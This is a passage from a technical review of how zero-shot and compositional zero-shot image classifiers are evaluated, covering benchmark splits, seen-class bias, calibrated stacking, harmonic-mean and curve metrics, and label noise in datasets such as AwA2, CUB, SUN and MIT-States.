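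Accuracy also depends on the kind of class held out. SYNC scored 15.8% on the 500 remaining classes with the most photographs and 5.8% on the 500 with the fewest. Xian and colleagues suggested that rare classes are harder because they are finer distinctions. But in *On zero-shot recognition of generic objects*, Hascoet, Ariki and Takiguchi (2019) found no significant link between the number of photographs and how fine the distinction was. They noticed that many of the classes with few photographs are vague concepts, such as "covering" or "ringer", on which the people labelling the photographs could not agree.

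### Passing the ImageNet test without understanding the new classes

Hascoet and colleagues also found that the nearest unseen ImageNet classes, labelled "two-hop", are actually one hop from a seen class, so each is the parent or child of a training class. Gowda and colleagues' rule against classes that contain one another would exclude all of them.

A shortcut is possible when each unseen class closely resembles a seen one. Suppose the seen classes are horses and television monitors, and the unseen ones are zebras and laptops. An ordinary classifier trained on the seen classes will label most zebras "horse" and most laptops "monitor". Renaming "horse" to "zebra" and "monitor" to "laptop" then gives mostly correct labels, even though the classifier has not learned what stripes or keyboards look like.

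Hascoet and colleagues gave each unseen ImageNet class the representation of its nearest seen class in the hierarchy. This method scored 20.3% on the nearest split, more than twice SYNC's 9.3%. Only ADGPM, which passes information along the hierarchy, did better, with 26.6%. So even a score of 20% on this split is no evidence that a method can combine familiar features into a new class.

They measure how vulnerable a split is with a structural ratio, which for an unseen class c is:

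r(c) = distance from c to the nearest seen class / distance from c to the nearest other unseen class

The ratio for a split is the average over its unseen classes. In the example, the zebra is two steps from the horse and four from the laptop, which gives 0.5. The nearest ImageNet split has a ratio of 0.55. In tests with 100 unseen classes each, the renaming trick worked well at low ratios but was barely better than guessing at the highest ones, while methods that use word vectors stayed well above chance.

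The team then built a test set of 500 classes with the highest ratio they could find. The trick scored 1.2% on it, ESZSL 13.5% and ADGPM 14.1%. ADGPM's large lead over simpler methods had almost disappeared, which suggests that much of that lead came from the shortcut. ConSE had beaten DeViSE on the old split but now scored lower. ConSE averages seen classes, so it benefits when each unseen class is next to a seen class. This may explain its good results on ImageNet better than the number of seen classes does.

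The old split also contains errors that lower the scores. Parent and child classes are both candidates, so a classifier that labels a vulture "raptor" gets no credit. One method had a reported accuracy of 21.8%, but between 27.8% and 40.4% of its answers were correct in meaning. Some descriptions are also wrong. For example, "cairn" is both a pile of stones and a breed of dog, and the two classes get the same word vector. After removing such classes, ambiguous photographs and overlapping labels, the team estimated that a simple linear method's error on this split fell from 86% to 61%. The reported accuracy therefore understated what the methods could do, while overstating the evidence that they were composing features.

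### Ten classes are a small sample

The clean test on AwA2 has 7,913 photographs but only ten animals, so it gives limited evidence of how a classifier does on animals in general. For a classifier that gets 60% of the photographs right, the standard error from the choice of photographs is about half a percentage point. That makes a three-point lead look convincing, but it doesn't account for the choice of animals.

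Suppose a method's accuracy varies from class to class with a standard deviation of s. If the unseen classes are a random sample of n, the standard error of their average is about:

s / √n

If the standard deviation of accuracy across classes is 30 points, the standard error of mean per-class accuracy is 9.5 points with ten held-out classes, 4.2 with 50 and 3.5 with 72. Testing on more photographs of the same ten animal classes hardly reduces this error.

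Two experiments support this. Xian and colleagues trained 12 methods on one version of Animals with Attributes and tested them on both versions, which have the same animals but different photographs. No method's accuracy differed by more than 2.3 points between the two. Molina and Sánchez (2021), in *Performance Variability in Zero-Shot Classification*, instead changed the classes, drawing 22 random splits of each dataset. The standard deviation of accuracy across splits was 8 to 10 points on the two versions of Animals with Attributes, but only 2 to 2.5 on CUB and SUN.

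They then compared two compatibility functions, ESZSL and SJE, on the same splits. On AwA2, ESZSL led by 2.1 points on average, but a difference this large would arise by chance about 18% of the time (p = 0.18). On CUB, SJE led by 2.4 points (p ≈ 0.000002). A gap of about two points is therefore strong evidence of a real difference on CUB but weak evidence on AwA2. Comparing the scores in pairs shows this because a hard split lowers both.

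The test can be repeated over many splits, but not over all of them, since there are about ten billion ways to choose ten animals from 50. *A Large-scale Attribute Dataset for Zero-shot Learning* (2018) needs only five runs. It divides the classes into five groups, each with a fifth of every broader category, and holds out one group at a time, so that every class is unseen exactly once. Five runs may still be too few. In a related problem, detecting inputs from unknown classes, *Addressing Randomness in Evaluation Protocols for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) ran 100 random seeds on each of five class splits and found that results varied considerably even within a single split.

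Random splits also tend to reintroduce contamination. ESZSL averaged 71.5% over Molina and Sánchez's random splits of AwA2, compared with 58.6% on the clean split with the same kind of features, probably because many of the randomly chosen animals were ImageNet classes. Avoiding contamination limits the number of possible splits. UCF101 has only 31 classes without a counterpart in Kinetics, and the clean split already uses all of them.

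### Measuring how much the split matters

Rossi, Fiorentino and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizability and robustness evaluation of attribute-based zero-shot learning*, turn this variation into something to report alongside accuracy. They define two quantities, and for both a lower value is better:

generalisability = variance of accuracy across splits

robustness = average accuracy over all splits − lowest accuracy over a set of deliberately difficult splits

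They applied these to three generative models, CLSWGAN, TF-VAEGAN and FREE. To separate the effect of the split from training noise, they retrained each model first on the clean split with different random seeds, then on random class splits. On Animals with Attributes, the normalised standard deviation of CLSWGAN's accuracy was 0.6 across seeds and 6.2 across splits. For TF-VAEGAN it was 0.7 and 5.0, and for FREE 2.1 and 3.7. These figures are rough because each group had only six runs, but accuracy varied more across splits than across seeds for all three models.

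The difficult splits are built from the class-attribute matrix. One trains on the classes with the highest total attribute values and holds out those with the lowest. Another trains on typical classes, whose rows in the matrix lie close to the others, and holds out the unusual ones. Each has an inverse that reverses the choice. The table gives TF-VAEGAN's accuracy in the classic test.

| Split | Animals with Attributes | CUB | SUN |
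|---|---|---|---|
| Clean split of Xian and colleagues | 63.4 | 61.2 | 65.4 |
| Attribute-rich classes seen | 52.5 | 52.4 | 46.7 |
| Attribute-poor classes seen | 55.8 | 51.9 | 51.0 |
| Typical classes seen | 45.2 | 37.7 | 39.4 |
| Unusual classes seen | 43.3 | 60.3 | 40.2 |

The other two models followed much the same pattern. Holding out the unusual classes lowered scores by 18 to 26 points, so a classifier that does well on the benchmark may do much worse on classes unlike those it was trained on. On Animals with Attributes, holding out the typical classes lowered scores just as much, perhaps because typical animals have similar rows and are easy to confuse.

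Rossi and colleagues also varied the number of seen classes while testing on the same five unseen animals. TF-VAEGAN scored 85.5% with 30 seen classes, 69.3% with 35, 81.1% with 40 and 96.6% with 45. The score fell when they added the first five classes and rose with each later addition. With only five unseen classes, which animals the model has seen can matter as much as how many.

These experiments break two of the rules for a sound split. For each run, the team reported the training epoch with the best test result, which means they tuned on the unseen classes. Their feature extractor had also trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so their new splits can contain leaked classes. Both flaws tend to raise the scores, so the true losses on the difficult splits may be larger. Leaked classes might also explain why random splits often gave higher accuracy than the clean one, though Rossi and colleagues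 attribute this to the clean split being less varied.

### When the classifier gets unlabelled test examples

A transductive test gives the method unlabelled examples of the unseen classes, which an inductive test withholds. The normal-distribution model of Zhao and colleagues is a simple case of how a method can use such examples. It begins with the distributions it predicts from the class descriptions, then repeats two steps. In one, it estimates how likely each photograph x is to belong to each unseen class k:

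p(k | x) = πₖ N(x; μₖ, Σₖ) / Σⱼ πⱼ N(x; μⱼ, Σⱼ)

Here N is the normal distribution with mean μₖ and spread Σₖ, and πₖ is the estimated share of photographs from class k. In the other step, it recalculates each class's mean, spread and share from all the photographs, weighting each photograph by p(k | x). The distributions gradually move from where the descriptions placed them to where the photographs are.

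Over 300 random splits, this raised accuracy on Animals with Attributes from 72.1% to 87.4%, and on CUB from 59.9% to 63.4%. The descriptions were still essential, because when the team started from randomly chosen photographs instead, the procedure found groups but could not match them to names. Accuracy was then 9.5% on the animals and 2.0% on the birds, no better than guessing. Xian and colleagues saw a similar gain on the clean split of AwA2, where GFZSL's accuracy rose from 63.8% to 78.6%.

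Part of this gain comes from information the classic test unintentionally provides. Every unlabelled photograph belongs to one of the ten unseen classes, so the method never has to tell unseen classes from seen ones. When Xian and colleagues ran the generalised test, the transductive version of ALE was no better than the original on any dataset.

A transductive test lets the method adapt to the unlabelled test images, and whether this is legitimate depends on what the tester wants to know. Someone with an archive of unlabelled wildlife photographs and a list of the species in it could adapt a classifier in the same way, and an inductive test, which doesn't allow this, would underestimate how well it works. A transductive test would be wrong for a classifier that must recognise a new class from the first example it meets, since there is no collection of examples to adapt to yet. To check whether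 the gain extends beyond the images used for adaptation, a tester can let the method adapt to half of the unlabelled photographs and score it on the other half.

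## Scoring seen and unseen classes together

For a given split, the score depends on how the tester averages over classes and which answers the classifier may give.

### Averaging over classes

The number of photographs per class often varies widely. AwA2, for instance, has 1,645 photographs of horses and only 100 of moles. If a test contains 900 horses and 100 moles, a classifier that always answers "horse" labels 90% of the photographs correctly but gets every mole wrong.

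Per-class accuracy corrects for this by computing the share of correct answers within each class and then averaging the shares:

per-class accuracy = (1/K) Σ (correct answers in class c / photographs in class c)

The sum runs over all K classes. In the example, the classifier gets 100% on horses and 0% on moles, so its per-class accuracy is 50%, no better than guessing. Xian and colleagues adopted the measure because they wanted methods to do well on classes with few examples too.

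Averaging accuracy per class rather than per photograph can change which method looks better. Le Cacheux, Le Borgne and Crucianu (2018), in *From Classical to Generalized Zero-Shot Learning*, re-implemented six published methods and two forms of ridge regression, and scored them both ways. In the classic test on CUB, where the classes have similar numbers of photographs, the two measures never differed by more than 0.2 points. On AwA2, SJE scored higher than SAE per class (63.8% against 63.5%) but lower per photograph (61.6% against 65.4%).

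A drawback of per-class accuracy is that each photograph from a small class counts for more. In the example, one mole counts as much as nine horses, so a few unlucky errors on moles can move the score. If users really do photograph nine horses for every mole, accuracy per photograph better predicts how often they will get a right answer. But per-class accuracy is the natural choice for testing generalisation to new classes, since the question is how many classes the classifier can handle.

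### What the classic test gives away

The classic test allows only unseen classes as answers, so if horses were in training, a classifier can't label a photograph of a zebra "horse", although that is probably the easiest mistake to make. The test in effect gives away that the animal belongs to none of the training classes.

A user of the classifier would rarely have this information. Chao, Changpinyo and colleagues (2016), in *An Empirical Study and Analysis of Generalized Zero-Shot Learning*, add that seen classes are often the most common objects in practice, so a useful classifier must recognise them too.

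The generalised test therefore lets the classifier choose among all the classes, and includes new photographs of the seen ones. On the clean split of AwA2, it adds 5,882 photographs of the 40 seen animals to the 7,913 of the unseen ones. It gives separate accuracies for the seen and unseen classes. Xian and colleagues ran it with the same trained models they had used for the classic test.

| Method | Classic test | Unseen classes, all 50 answers allowed | Seen classes, all 50 answers allowed |
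|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attribute prediction | 46.1 | 0.0 | 84.7 |
| ConSE | 44.5 | 0.5 | 90.6 |
| GFZSL | 63.8 | 2.5 | 80.1 |
| SYNC | 46.6 | 10.0 | 90.5 |
| ALE | 62.5 | 14.0 | 81.8 |
| DeViSE | 59.7 | 17.1 | 74.7 |

Direct attribute prediction correctly names almost half of the unseen animals in the classic test but none of them in the generalised test. GFZSL is the best of the six methods in the classic test and among the worst in the generalised one. All six still recognise most photographs of seen animals.

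Chao and colleagues had found the same pattern in 2016 on the original Animals with Attributes. When seen classes were added to the possible answers, the accuracy of one version of SYNC on unseen classes fell from 70.1% to 0.3%, while its accuracy on seen classes stayed at 67.3%. This happened even though they used the old, contaminated split, where the features already separated most of the unseen animals.

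### Why seen classes win

The seen-class bias in these results comes mainly from the absence of unseen classes in training. Every training photograph belongs to a seen class, so training raises the score of the correct seen class above those of the other seen classes. The classifier is never shown a zebra as an example of something that is not a horse, so it doesn't learn to lower the "horse" score when an animal has stripes. Chao and colleagues attribute the bias to this lack of negative examples.

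Their experiments support the explanation. When they trained ordinary classifiers on labelled photographs of both groups, the accuracies were well balanced without any correction.

Attribute prediction is biased for a related reason. Ridge regression predicts a weighted sum of the seen classes' attribute rows, so its predictions tend to lie near those rows. In the earlier example with horses, tigers and pandas as seen classes, the model predicted 0.6 for hooves, 0.3 for stripes and 1.1 for fur from a photograph of a zebra. The squared distance from this prediction is 0.26 to the horse's row (1, 0, 1), 0.66 to the zebra's (1, 1, 1) and 1.66 to that of a dolphin, which has none of the three attributes. The classifier therefore labels the photograph "zebra" if zebras and dolphins are the only candidates, but "horse" if horses are included.

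The scores of seen and unseen classes may also be on different scales. Heyden and colleagues point this out for CAST, in which ridge regression supplies only the weights of the unseen classes. Comparing the scores directly then favours the seen classes. Methods that generate artificial examples of unseen classes reduce this bias during training, because their final classifier trains on both groups.

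### Combining the two accuracies

Xian and colleagues summarise the generalised test by the harmonic mean of the two accuracies:

H = 2 × S × U / (S + U)

S and U are the per-class accuracies on seen and unseen classes. A classifier with S = 80% and U = 10% has a harmonic mean of H = 1,600 / 90 = 17.8%. Its ordinary average would be 45%, even though it misclassifies nine out of ten photographs of unseen classes. With U = 10%, H can't exceed 18.2% even if S is 100%.

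The harmonic mean therefore rises more when a classifier improves on the group where it is weaker. Raising S from 80% to 90% in the example lifts H by only 0.2 points, while raising U from 10% to 20% lifts it by 14.2. This suits a test of generalisation, but an H of 17.8% does not mean that the classifier gets 17.8% of its answers right. H also gives seen and unseen classes equal weight, however often each occurs in use.

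### Subtracting a constant from the seen scores

Since the scores of seen classes are usually too high, Chao and colleagues proposed lowering them all by the same amount, which they call calibrated stacking:

prediction = argmax over all classes c of [ f(x, c) − γ · 1(c is seen) ]

Here f(x, c) is the score of class c for photograph x, and 1(c is seen) equals 1 for a seen class and 0 for an unseen one. Setting γ = 0 gives the uncorrected rule. A very large γ rules out every seen class, as in the classic test, and a very negative γ rules out every unseen class. If the scores are logarithms of probabilities, subtracting γ = 2 divides the probability of every seen class by about 7.4.

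The constant affects only the choice between the highest-scoring seen class and the highest-scoring unseen class, not which classes those are. For each photograph, the rule picks the seen class if its score is more than γ above the unseen class's score. Accuracy on the unseen classes therefore can't exceed that of the classic test, and equals it only if the rule assigns no photograph of an unseen class to a seen class.

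In the following invented example, the classifier would correctly name 80% of the seen-class photographs if it could choose only among seen classes, and 60% of the unseen-class photographs if it could choose only among unseen classes. The example also assumes that the lead is unrelated to whether the choice within a group is right.

| γ | Seen-class photographs with lead above γ | Unseen-class photographs with lead above γ | S | U | H |
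|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 95% | 80 | 3 | 5.8 |
| 1 | 95% | 75% | 76 | 15 | 25.1 |
| 2 | 85% | 45% | 68 | 33 | 44.4 |
| 3 | 65% | 20% | 52 | 48 | 49.9 |
| 4 | 40% | 5% | 32 | 57 | 41.0 |

So a single trained model can have a harmonic mean of 5.8% or 49.9%, depending on one number the tester sets after training. The correction works because photographs of seen classes tend to have larger leads than photographs of unseen ones. Le Cacheux and colleagues found a likely reason in ridge regression. It predicts attributes more accurately for new photographs of seen classes because it has already been fitted to other photographs of those classes.

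### Reporting the whole curve

Plotting S against U for every value of γ gives the seen-unseen accuracy curve. Chao and colleagues summarise the curve by the area under it (AUSUC). In the example, joining the points with straight lines gives an area of about 0.38. The maximum is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, which the model would reach if the lead separated the two groups perfectly.

Chao and colleagues measured an area of 0.398 for the version of SYNC that correctly named 0.3% of the unseen animals. Given its accuracy within each group, the largest area it could have reached is 0.701 × 0.673 = 0.47. The model had therefore learned most of what it needed to tell unseen animals from seen ones, but this did not show in its uncorrected predictions.

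*Classifier and Exemplar Synthesis for Zero-Shot Learning* (2018) argues against comparing methods by the harmonic mean because it measures each method at a single degree of bias, which varies between methods. In Le Cacheux and colleagues' results on AwA2, ESZSL had a higher harmonic mean than SYNC without calibration (39.9% against 30.6%). Calibration reversed the ranking, with SYNC at 61.0% and ESZSL at 53.6%, so the uncalibrated comparison mostly measured which method had the smaller bias.

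A paper that compares methods should therefore report the curve, or at least its area, especially if nobody knows how often new classes will appear in use. If the mix of seen and unseen classes is known, performance at the γ chosen for that mix matters more, so the developer should report S and U at that γ. For example, if 95% of inputs come from seen classes, the classifier in the table gets 76% of inputs right at γ = 0 but only 52% at γ = 3, where its harmonic mean is highest.

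The area under the curve includes trade-offs that no user would want, and two curves that cross can have the same area. On the nearest unseen ImageNet classes, Chao and colleagues found areas of 0.042 for ConSE and 0.044 for SYNC, although neither curve lay above the other throughout. Plotting the curves shows where they cross.

On a selection of 2,000 ImageNet classes, half of them unseen, SYNC with word vectors reached an area under the seen-unseen accuracy curve of 0.04, while a classifier trained on labelled photographs of all the classes reached 0.35. When Chao and colleagues replaced each word vector with the average image features of photographs of the class, SYNC's area rose to 0.25. This is not a true zero-shot test, because it uses photographs of the unseen classes, but it suggests that most of the shortfall came from weak class descriptions.

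### Choosing γ without the unseen classes

Picking the γ with the highest harmonic mean on the test photographs would be tuning on the unseen classes. Le Cacheux and colleagues avoid this by imitating the generalised test within the seen classes. On AwA2, the procedure has four steps:

1. Let the 13 validation classes play the part of unseen ones, and hold back a fifth of the training photographs of the other 27 seen classes.
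2. Train on the remaining photographs of the 27 classes.
3. Score the held-back photographs together with those of the 13 classes, and find the γ that gives the highest harmonic mean.
4. Retrain on all 40 classes and subtract the same γ from their scores in the real test.

*Efficient Gaussian Process Model on Class-Imbalanced Datasets for Generalized Zero-Shot Learning* (2022) fits γ on validation classes in a similar way. In a supplement to *An Empirical Study and Analysis of Generalized Zero-Shot Learning*, Chao and colleagues split the seen classes into five groups and treat each group as unseen once. They use the average area to choose the model's other settings, and suggest that someone who needs a single γ could also derive it from an estimate of how often unseen classes occur.

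The procedure assumes that the bias against the stand-in classes resembles the bias against the real unseen ones. This is doubtful on aPY, where DeViSE averaged 55.2% on its validation classes and 29.0% on the test classes in the classic test. A γ chosen on the same validation classes may therefore also be wrong. Retraining on more classes can also change the scale of the scores.

Other hyperparameters may also need different values for the generalised test. In ridge regression, a larger λ generally lowers accuracy on the seen classes, which the classic test does not measure. When Le Cacheux and colleagues chose λ for the generalised test, they almost always selected the same value or a smaller one. This added 0.4 points to the average harmonic mean on AwA2 and 1.1 on CUB, far less than calibration did.

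Recent methods often include this correction. *Mutually Causal Semantic Distillation Network for Zero-Shot Learning* (2026) adds 1 to the score of every unseen class, which is equivalent to γ = 1. *Progressive Semantic-Visual Mutual Adaption for Generalized Zero-Shot Learning* (2023) uses calibrated stacking at test time and also trains the model to give seen and unseen classes scores with similar means and variances. CAST converts seen-class and unseen-class scores to probabilities separately, then answers from the group with the more confident top choice. It can use held-out seen classes to tune how sharply each set of scores turns into probabilities.

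*A Review of Generalized Zero-Shot Learning Methods* (2020) describes another approach, in which a separate detector decides whether a photograph belongs to a seen class before the classifier names it. Chao and colleagues tried two such detectors with SYNC on Animals with Attributes, and got areas of 0.420 and 0.378, compared with 0.568 for calibrated stacking. They suspect the detectors did worse because modelling all the seen classes as a whole loses the differences between them.

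### Recent scores and where the gains come from

Two methods from 2026, their own AAVS and SAGE, have the highest harmonic means in a comparison by Pu and colleagues. The table gives S, U and H for these and two older methods. ALE's figures come from Xian and colleagues and include no calibration.

| Method | AwA2: S / U / H | CUB: S / U / H | SUN: S / U / H |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE | 81.8 / 14.0 / 23.9 | 62.8 / 23.7 / 34.4 | 33.1 / 21.8 / 26.3 |
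| f-VAEGAN (2019) | 70.6 / 57.6 / 63.5 | 60.1 / 48.4 / 53.6 | 38.0 / 45.1 / 41.3 |
| SAGE (2026) | 87.2 / 78.1 / 82.4 | 77.5 / 75.1 / 76.3 | 52.2 / 63.7 / 57.4 |
| AAVS (2026) | 85.0 / 82.1 / 83.5 | 81.0 / 74.2 / 77.4 | 54.0 / 58.9 / 56.3 |

On AwA2, AAVS classifies unseen animals with 85.4% accuracy in the classic test and 82.1% when the 40 seen classes are also possible answers, so little bias towards seen classes remains. On SUN, its accuracy on unseen classes falls from 75.8% to 58.9% when the 645 seen types of scene are added as possible answers. Some of that fall would occur without any bias, because a longer list contains more classes that look alike.

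Le Cacheux and colleagues measured the effect of calibration alone, using the same eight methods and ResNet-101 features. Calibration raised the average harmonic mean from 28.2% to 56.7% on AwA2 and from 28.5% to 41.1% on CUB. On AwA2, ALE's harmonic mean rose from 26.9% to 55.8%. This gain is nearly half the gap between uncalibrated ALE and AAVS, and it did not require better features or a better model of the animals.

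Calibration also makes some apparent progress look smaller. After tuning both γ and λ for the generalised test, the better of the two ridge regressions reached 64.0% on AwA2, about the same as the 63.5% published for f-VAEGAN, a much more elaborate generative method. On CUB, f-VAEGAN kept a clear lead, with 53.6% against 43.5%.

The effect of better features is harder to isolate. Le Cacheux and colleagues made a small change, keeping ResNet-101 but averaging its features over ten crops of each photograph. This raised the mean of the eight calibrated scores by about 1 point on AwA2 and 3 on CUB. Pu and colleagues replaced the network and ran f-VAEGAN with plain attributes on features from a ViT. Compared with the published f-VAEGAN scores, the harmonic mean rose by 2 points on AwA2, 19 on CUB and 12 on SUN. The comparison is rough, since the two sets of results come from different papers and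 Pu and colleagues also retrained the ViT for CUB.

With the ViT, their changes to the class descriptions added 18 points on AwA2, 5 on CUB and 3 on SUN. In Zhang and colleagues' ablation tests, the complete SAGE beat its baseline by 15 points on AwA2, 13 on CUB and 21 on SUN. Together, the studies suggest that calibration gives the largest single gain on AwA2, but newer features probably matter more on CUB.

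### Classes without a description

Even in the generalised test, every photograph belongs to a class on the list. Parameswaran, Fang and colleagues (2025) remove this restriction in *Learning to Identify Seen, Unseen and Unknown in the Open World*. They add unknown classes to the seen and unseen ones and call the task open-set zero-shot learning. The classifier has neither examples nor descriptions of the unknown classes and must reject photographs of them.

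To build such a test from an existing dataset, the team randomly chose half of the unseen classes and withheld their descriptions. CUB then has 150 seen, 25 unseen and 25 unknown species. They combine the three accuracies in a weighted harmonic mean:

HM = 1 / (0.5/S + 0.25/U + 0.25/R)

R is the share of unknown-class photographs that the classifier rejects. The seen classes get half the weight because the classifier has real examples of them. A classifier that rejects everything has a perfect R but an HM of zero.

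Their own method first compares a photograph with the descriptions of the seen classes and accepts it as seen if the best similarity exceeds a threshold. Otherwise, it does the same with the unseen classes, using a model trained on artificial examples, and rejects the photograph if this similarity is also too low. The table shows some of the results on CUB, in percent. GSMFlow is a generative zero-shot method, and CLIPN is a variant of CLIP designed to reject unknown inputs.

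| Method | S | U | R | HM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPN | 61.7 | 57.7 | 13.7 | 32.2 |
| CLIP with a confidence threshold | 57.1 | 57.7 | 30.4 | 46.7 |
| GSMFlow with a confidence threshold | 41.4 | 39.1 | 70.7 | 45.3 |
| Two-stage method | 46.1 | 41.9 | 53.8 | 47.5 |

The two versions of CLIP name the birds best but usually give an unknown bird the name of a listed species. GSMFlow rejects most unknown birds but gives many wrong answers on the others. The two-stage method has the highest combined score, but its lead over CLIP with a threshold is smaller than the variation between runs, which is 2 to 3 points for each. On SUN it leads more clearly, scoring 32.1% against 26.8% for CLIPN, the next best.

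Raising the thresholds increases R and lowers S and U, so, as with γ, a single HM describes only one of many possible trade-offs. The result also depends on the unknown classes, which here are birds that closely resemble the listed species. A test with photographs of lorries as the unknown class would probably be much easier.

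## Testing on new combinations of known attributes and objects

Compositional zero-shot learning tests whether a classifier can recognise new combinations of familiar attributes and objects. When a classifier mislabels a new animal, the error may come from a lack of this ability or from the unfamiliar animal itself. In the compositional test, a classifier trained on photographs with labels such as "red wine" and "old tomato" has to recognise a red tomato, a pair absent from training. The pair's two-word name serves as the side information.

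### Splitting and scoring the pairs

Misra, Gupta and Hebert (2017), in *From Red Wine to Red Tomato*, used MIT-States, a collection of photographs each labelled with one attribute and one object. They trained on 1,292 pairs and tested on 700 others, whose attributes and objects had all appeared separately in training. Multiplying the outputs of separate attribute and object classifiers gave the right pair for 9.8% of the test photographs. A network that combined the two classifiers into a single classifier for the pair reached 13.1%, compared with 0.14% for guessing.

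Only unseen pairs were possible answers in that test. Purushwalkam, Nickel and colleagues (2019) added the seen pairs to the possible answers in *Task-Driven Modular Networks for Zero-Shot Compositional Learning* and found that simple baselines then often beat the leading methods. Their data splits became standard. For MIT-States, the training set has 1,262 pairs, the test set has photographs of 400 seen and 400 unseen pairs, and the validation set uses a different 300 unseen pairs.

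Papers usually report accuracy for attributes, objects and whole pairs. A pair counts as correct only if both its attribute and its object are right. Papers also use the seen-unseen curve for pairs. The "best unseen" score is the accuracy at the end of the curve where only unseen pairs are possible answers.

### Closed and open worlds

In a closed-world test, the classifier gets a list of the unseen pairs that may occur. In an open-world test, any pairing of an attribute with an object is a possible answer. Usage varies, and *A causal view of compositional zero-shot recognition* (Atzmon, Kreuk and colleagues, 2020) calls a test "closed" when only unseen pairs are possible answers.

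MIT-States has 115 attributes and 245 objects, so there are 115 × 245 = 28,175 possible pairs. The closed-world list contains 1,262 + 400 = 1,662 of them, or about 6.8 per object. A classifier that always recognised the object and picked one of its listed attributes at random would get about 15% of the pairs right. If it picked from all 115 attributes instead, it would get about 0.9% right.

In *Open World Compositional Zero-Shot Learning*, Mancini, Naeem and colleagues (2021) measured how much accuracy depends on the list of candidate pairs. The table gives accuracy on MIT-States in percent, first in the closed world and then in the open world. LE+ matches images with word vectors for the attribute-object pair, TMN is the method of Purushwalkam and colleagues, and SymNet models how attributes change an object. CompCos is Mancini and colleagues' method, which they adapted for the open world.

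| Method | Unseen pairs (best) | Attributes | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LE+ | 20.1 → 2.5 | 23.5 → 10.9 | 26.3 → 21.5 |
| TMN | 20.1 → 0.9 | 23.3 → 6.1 | 26.5 → 15.9 |
| SymNet | 25.2 → 7.0 | 26.3 → 17.0 | 28.3 → 26.3 |
| CompCos | 24.6 → 10.0 | 27.9 → 18.8 | 31.8 → 27.7 |

Attribute accuracy fell more than object accuracy for every method, probably because the list of candidate pairs had ruled out most attributes for each object. Some loss was inevitable because the number of unseen candidate pairs rose from 400 to 26,913. Even LE+'s 2.5% is far above chance.

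Many of the added candidates are absurd, such as "ripe dog". CompCos estimates whether a pair is plausible by checking whether similar objects had the same attribute in training. For example, wet dogs in the training data make "wet cat" more plausible. This helps, but the estimates are crude, and "standing" ranked among the three least plausible attributes for a dog.

The appropriate test depends on the use. A shoe shop knows which materials each of its styles comes in, so it can supply a list of possible combinations. A system that describes arbitrary photographs has no such list, so a closed-world score would overestimate its accuracy.

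### The benchmarks and their faults

Three datasets dominate the field. In *Shift by Analogy for Compositional Zero-Shot Learning*, Liu, Li and Niu (2026) still test on three standard benchmarks, in both the closed-world and open-world settings. The figures below come from *Learning Graph Embeddings for Open World Compositional Zero-Shot Learning* (2021), except the last column, which is the number of seen and unseen test pairs divided by the number of possible pairs.

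| Dataset | Contents | Attributes × objects | Possible pairs | Seen / unseen test pairs | Share on the closed list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UT-Zappos | Shoes and their materials | 16 × 12 | 192 | 83 / 18 | 53% |
| MIT-States | Objects, materials and scenes | 115 × 245 | 28,175 | 1,262 / 400 | 5.9% |
| C-GQA | Objects in everyday scenes | 413 × 674 | 278,362 | 5,592 / 923 | 2.3% |

Removing the list reduces performance more when there are more possible pairs. For the best model in the same work, the area under the seen-unseen curve fell by 27% on UT-Zappos, 55% on MIT-States and 77% on C-GQA.

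MIT-States has the most serious fault. Its makers labelled the photographs automatically, using an early image search engine that relied on the text around each picture. *Learning Invariant Visual Representations for Compositional Zero-Shot Learning* (2022) mentions a brown ceramic pot labelled "pierced bear".

Atzmon and colleagues measured how often the attribute labels in MIT-States are wrong. They showed human raters one photograph for each of 500 attribute-object pairs and told them what the object was. The raters chose the best and second-best attribute from those that occur with that object in the dataset. Their first choice matched the label 32% of the time, and one of the two choices matched it 47% of the time, compared with 42% if the second choice had been random. The raters were paying attention, since the right attribute was always among their two choices on 30 easy control questions.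 Atzmon and colleagues estimated the label noise at about 70% and left MIT-States out of their evaluation.

That figure may be somewhat too high, since a photograph can show several attributes and a rater may choose a different one from the label. It still makes low scores hard to interpret. CompCos's closed-world attribute accuracy of 27.9% is not far below the raters' 32%, although the raters had the advantage of knowing the object.

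*WARM-CAT* (2026) provides a cleaned version of MIT-States, called MIT-States\*, with about 10,000 training images instead of 30,000. Models score higher on it despite the smaller training set, but its test images are also different, so scores on the two versions are not comparable.

The other two datasets have smaller problems. Naeem, Xian and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Graph Embeddings for Compositional Zero-shot Learning*, point out that photographs in UT-Zappos don't always show the difference between "leather" and "faux leather". They built C-GQA to provide cleaner labels and more pairs. All of these tests still give each image a single label, so a classifier may give a true answer and get no credit for it. Misra and colleagues give the example of a modern city that also has narrow streets. The problem is greater in the open-world setting, where more of the candidate labels are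 true of an image.

### Recombining parts or remembering pairs

Even with perfect labels, models often fail on new pairs. Atzmon and colleagues generated images of spheres, cubes and cylinders in eight colours, which makes 24 pairs. When half of the pairs were left out of training and all 24 were possible answers, separate colour and shape classifiers got 84.5% of the seen pairs right but only 18.9% of the unseen ones. Restricting the answers to unseen pairs raised accuracy on those pairs to 61.6%. This suggests that the classifiers had learned much about colour and shape but were biased towards the pairs from training.

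Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Can't I Open My Drawer?*, studied the same failure in video, with verbs in place of attributes. For example, a model that has seen people open drawers and close boxes must recognise someone closing a drawer. In one experiment, they built a training set in which each verb nearly always appeared with the same object. They tested CLIP on pairs that broke this link. It still recognised the objects well, but its verb accuracy was below chance. A model that had learned nothing about verbs would score at chance, so CLIP was inferring the verb from the object.

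They found a milder form of the problem under ordinary conditions. Sth-com, a dataset of 79,000 videos, has 161 verbs and 248 objects but covers only 12.8% of the possible pairs. When they trained an existing method, C2C, on it, the share of errors on unseen pairs in which the model predicted a seen pair rose from 53% to 63% during training.

They also compared pair accuracy with the product of verb and object accuracy, which is the pair accuracy expected if verb and object errors were independent. C2C got 46.3% of seen pairs right, 3.2 points above the product, and 30.1% of unseen pairs, 0.4 points below it. So the model gained from knowing which verbs and objects go together, but only for pairs it had seen.

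To weaken this habit, Ahn and colleagues pasted objects from one video into another to create new pairs, and penalised high scores for common pairs. They also trained the model to tell a video from the same video played backwards, since opening and closing a drawer look alike in still frames. Accuracy on unseen pairs rose to 33.9%, while accuracy on seen pairs fell to 45.0%. Both figures come from open-world tests, without a correction tuned on the test labels. Ahn and colleagues argue that the usual closed-world test hides a model's preference for seen pairs, and that tuning the correction on test labels inflates accuracy on unseen pairs.

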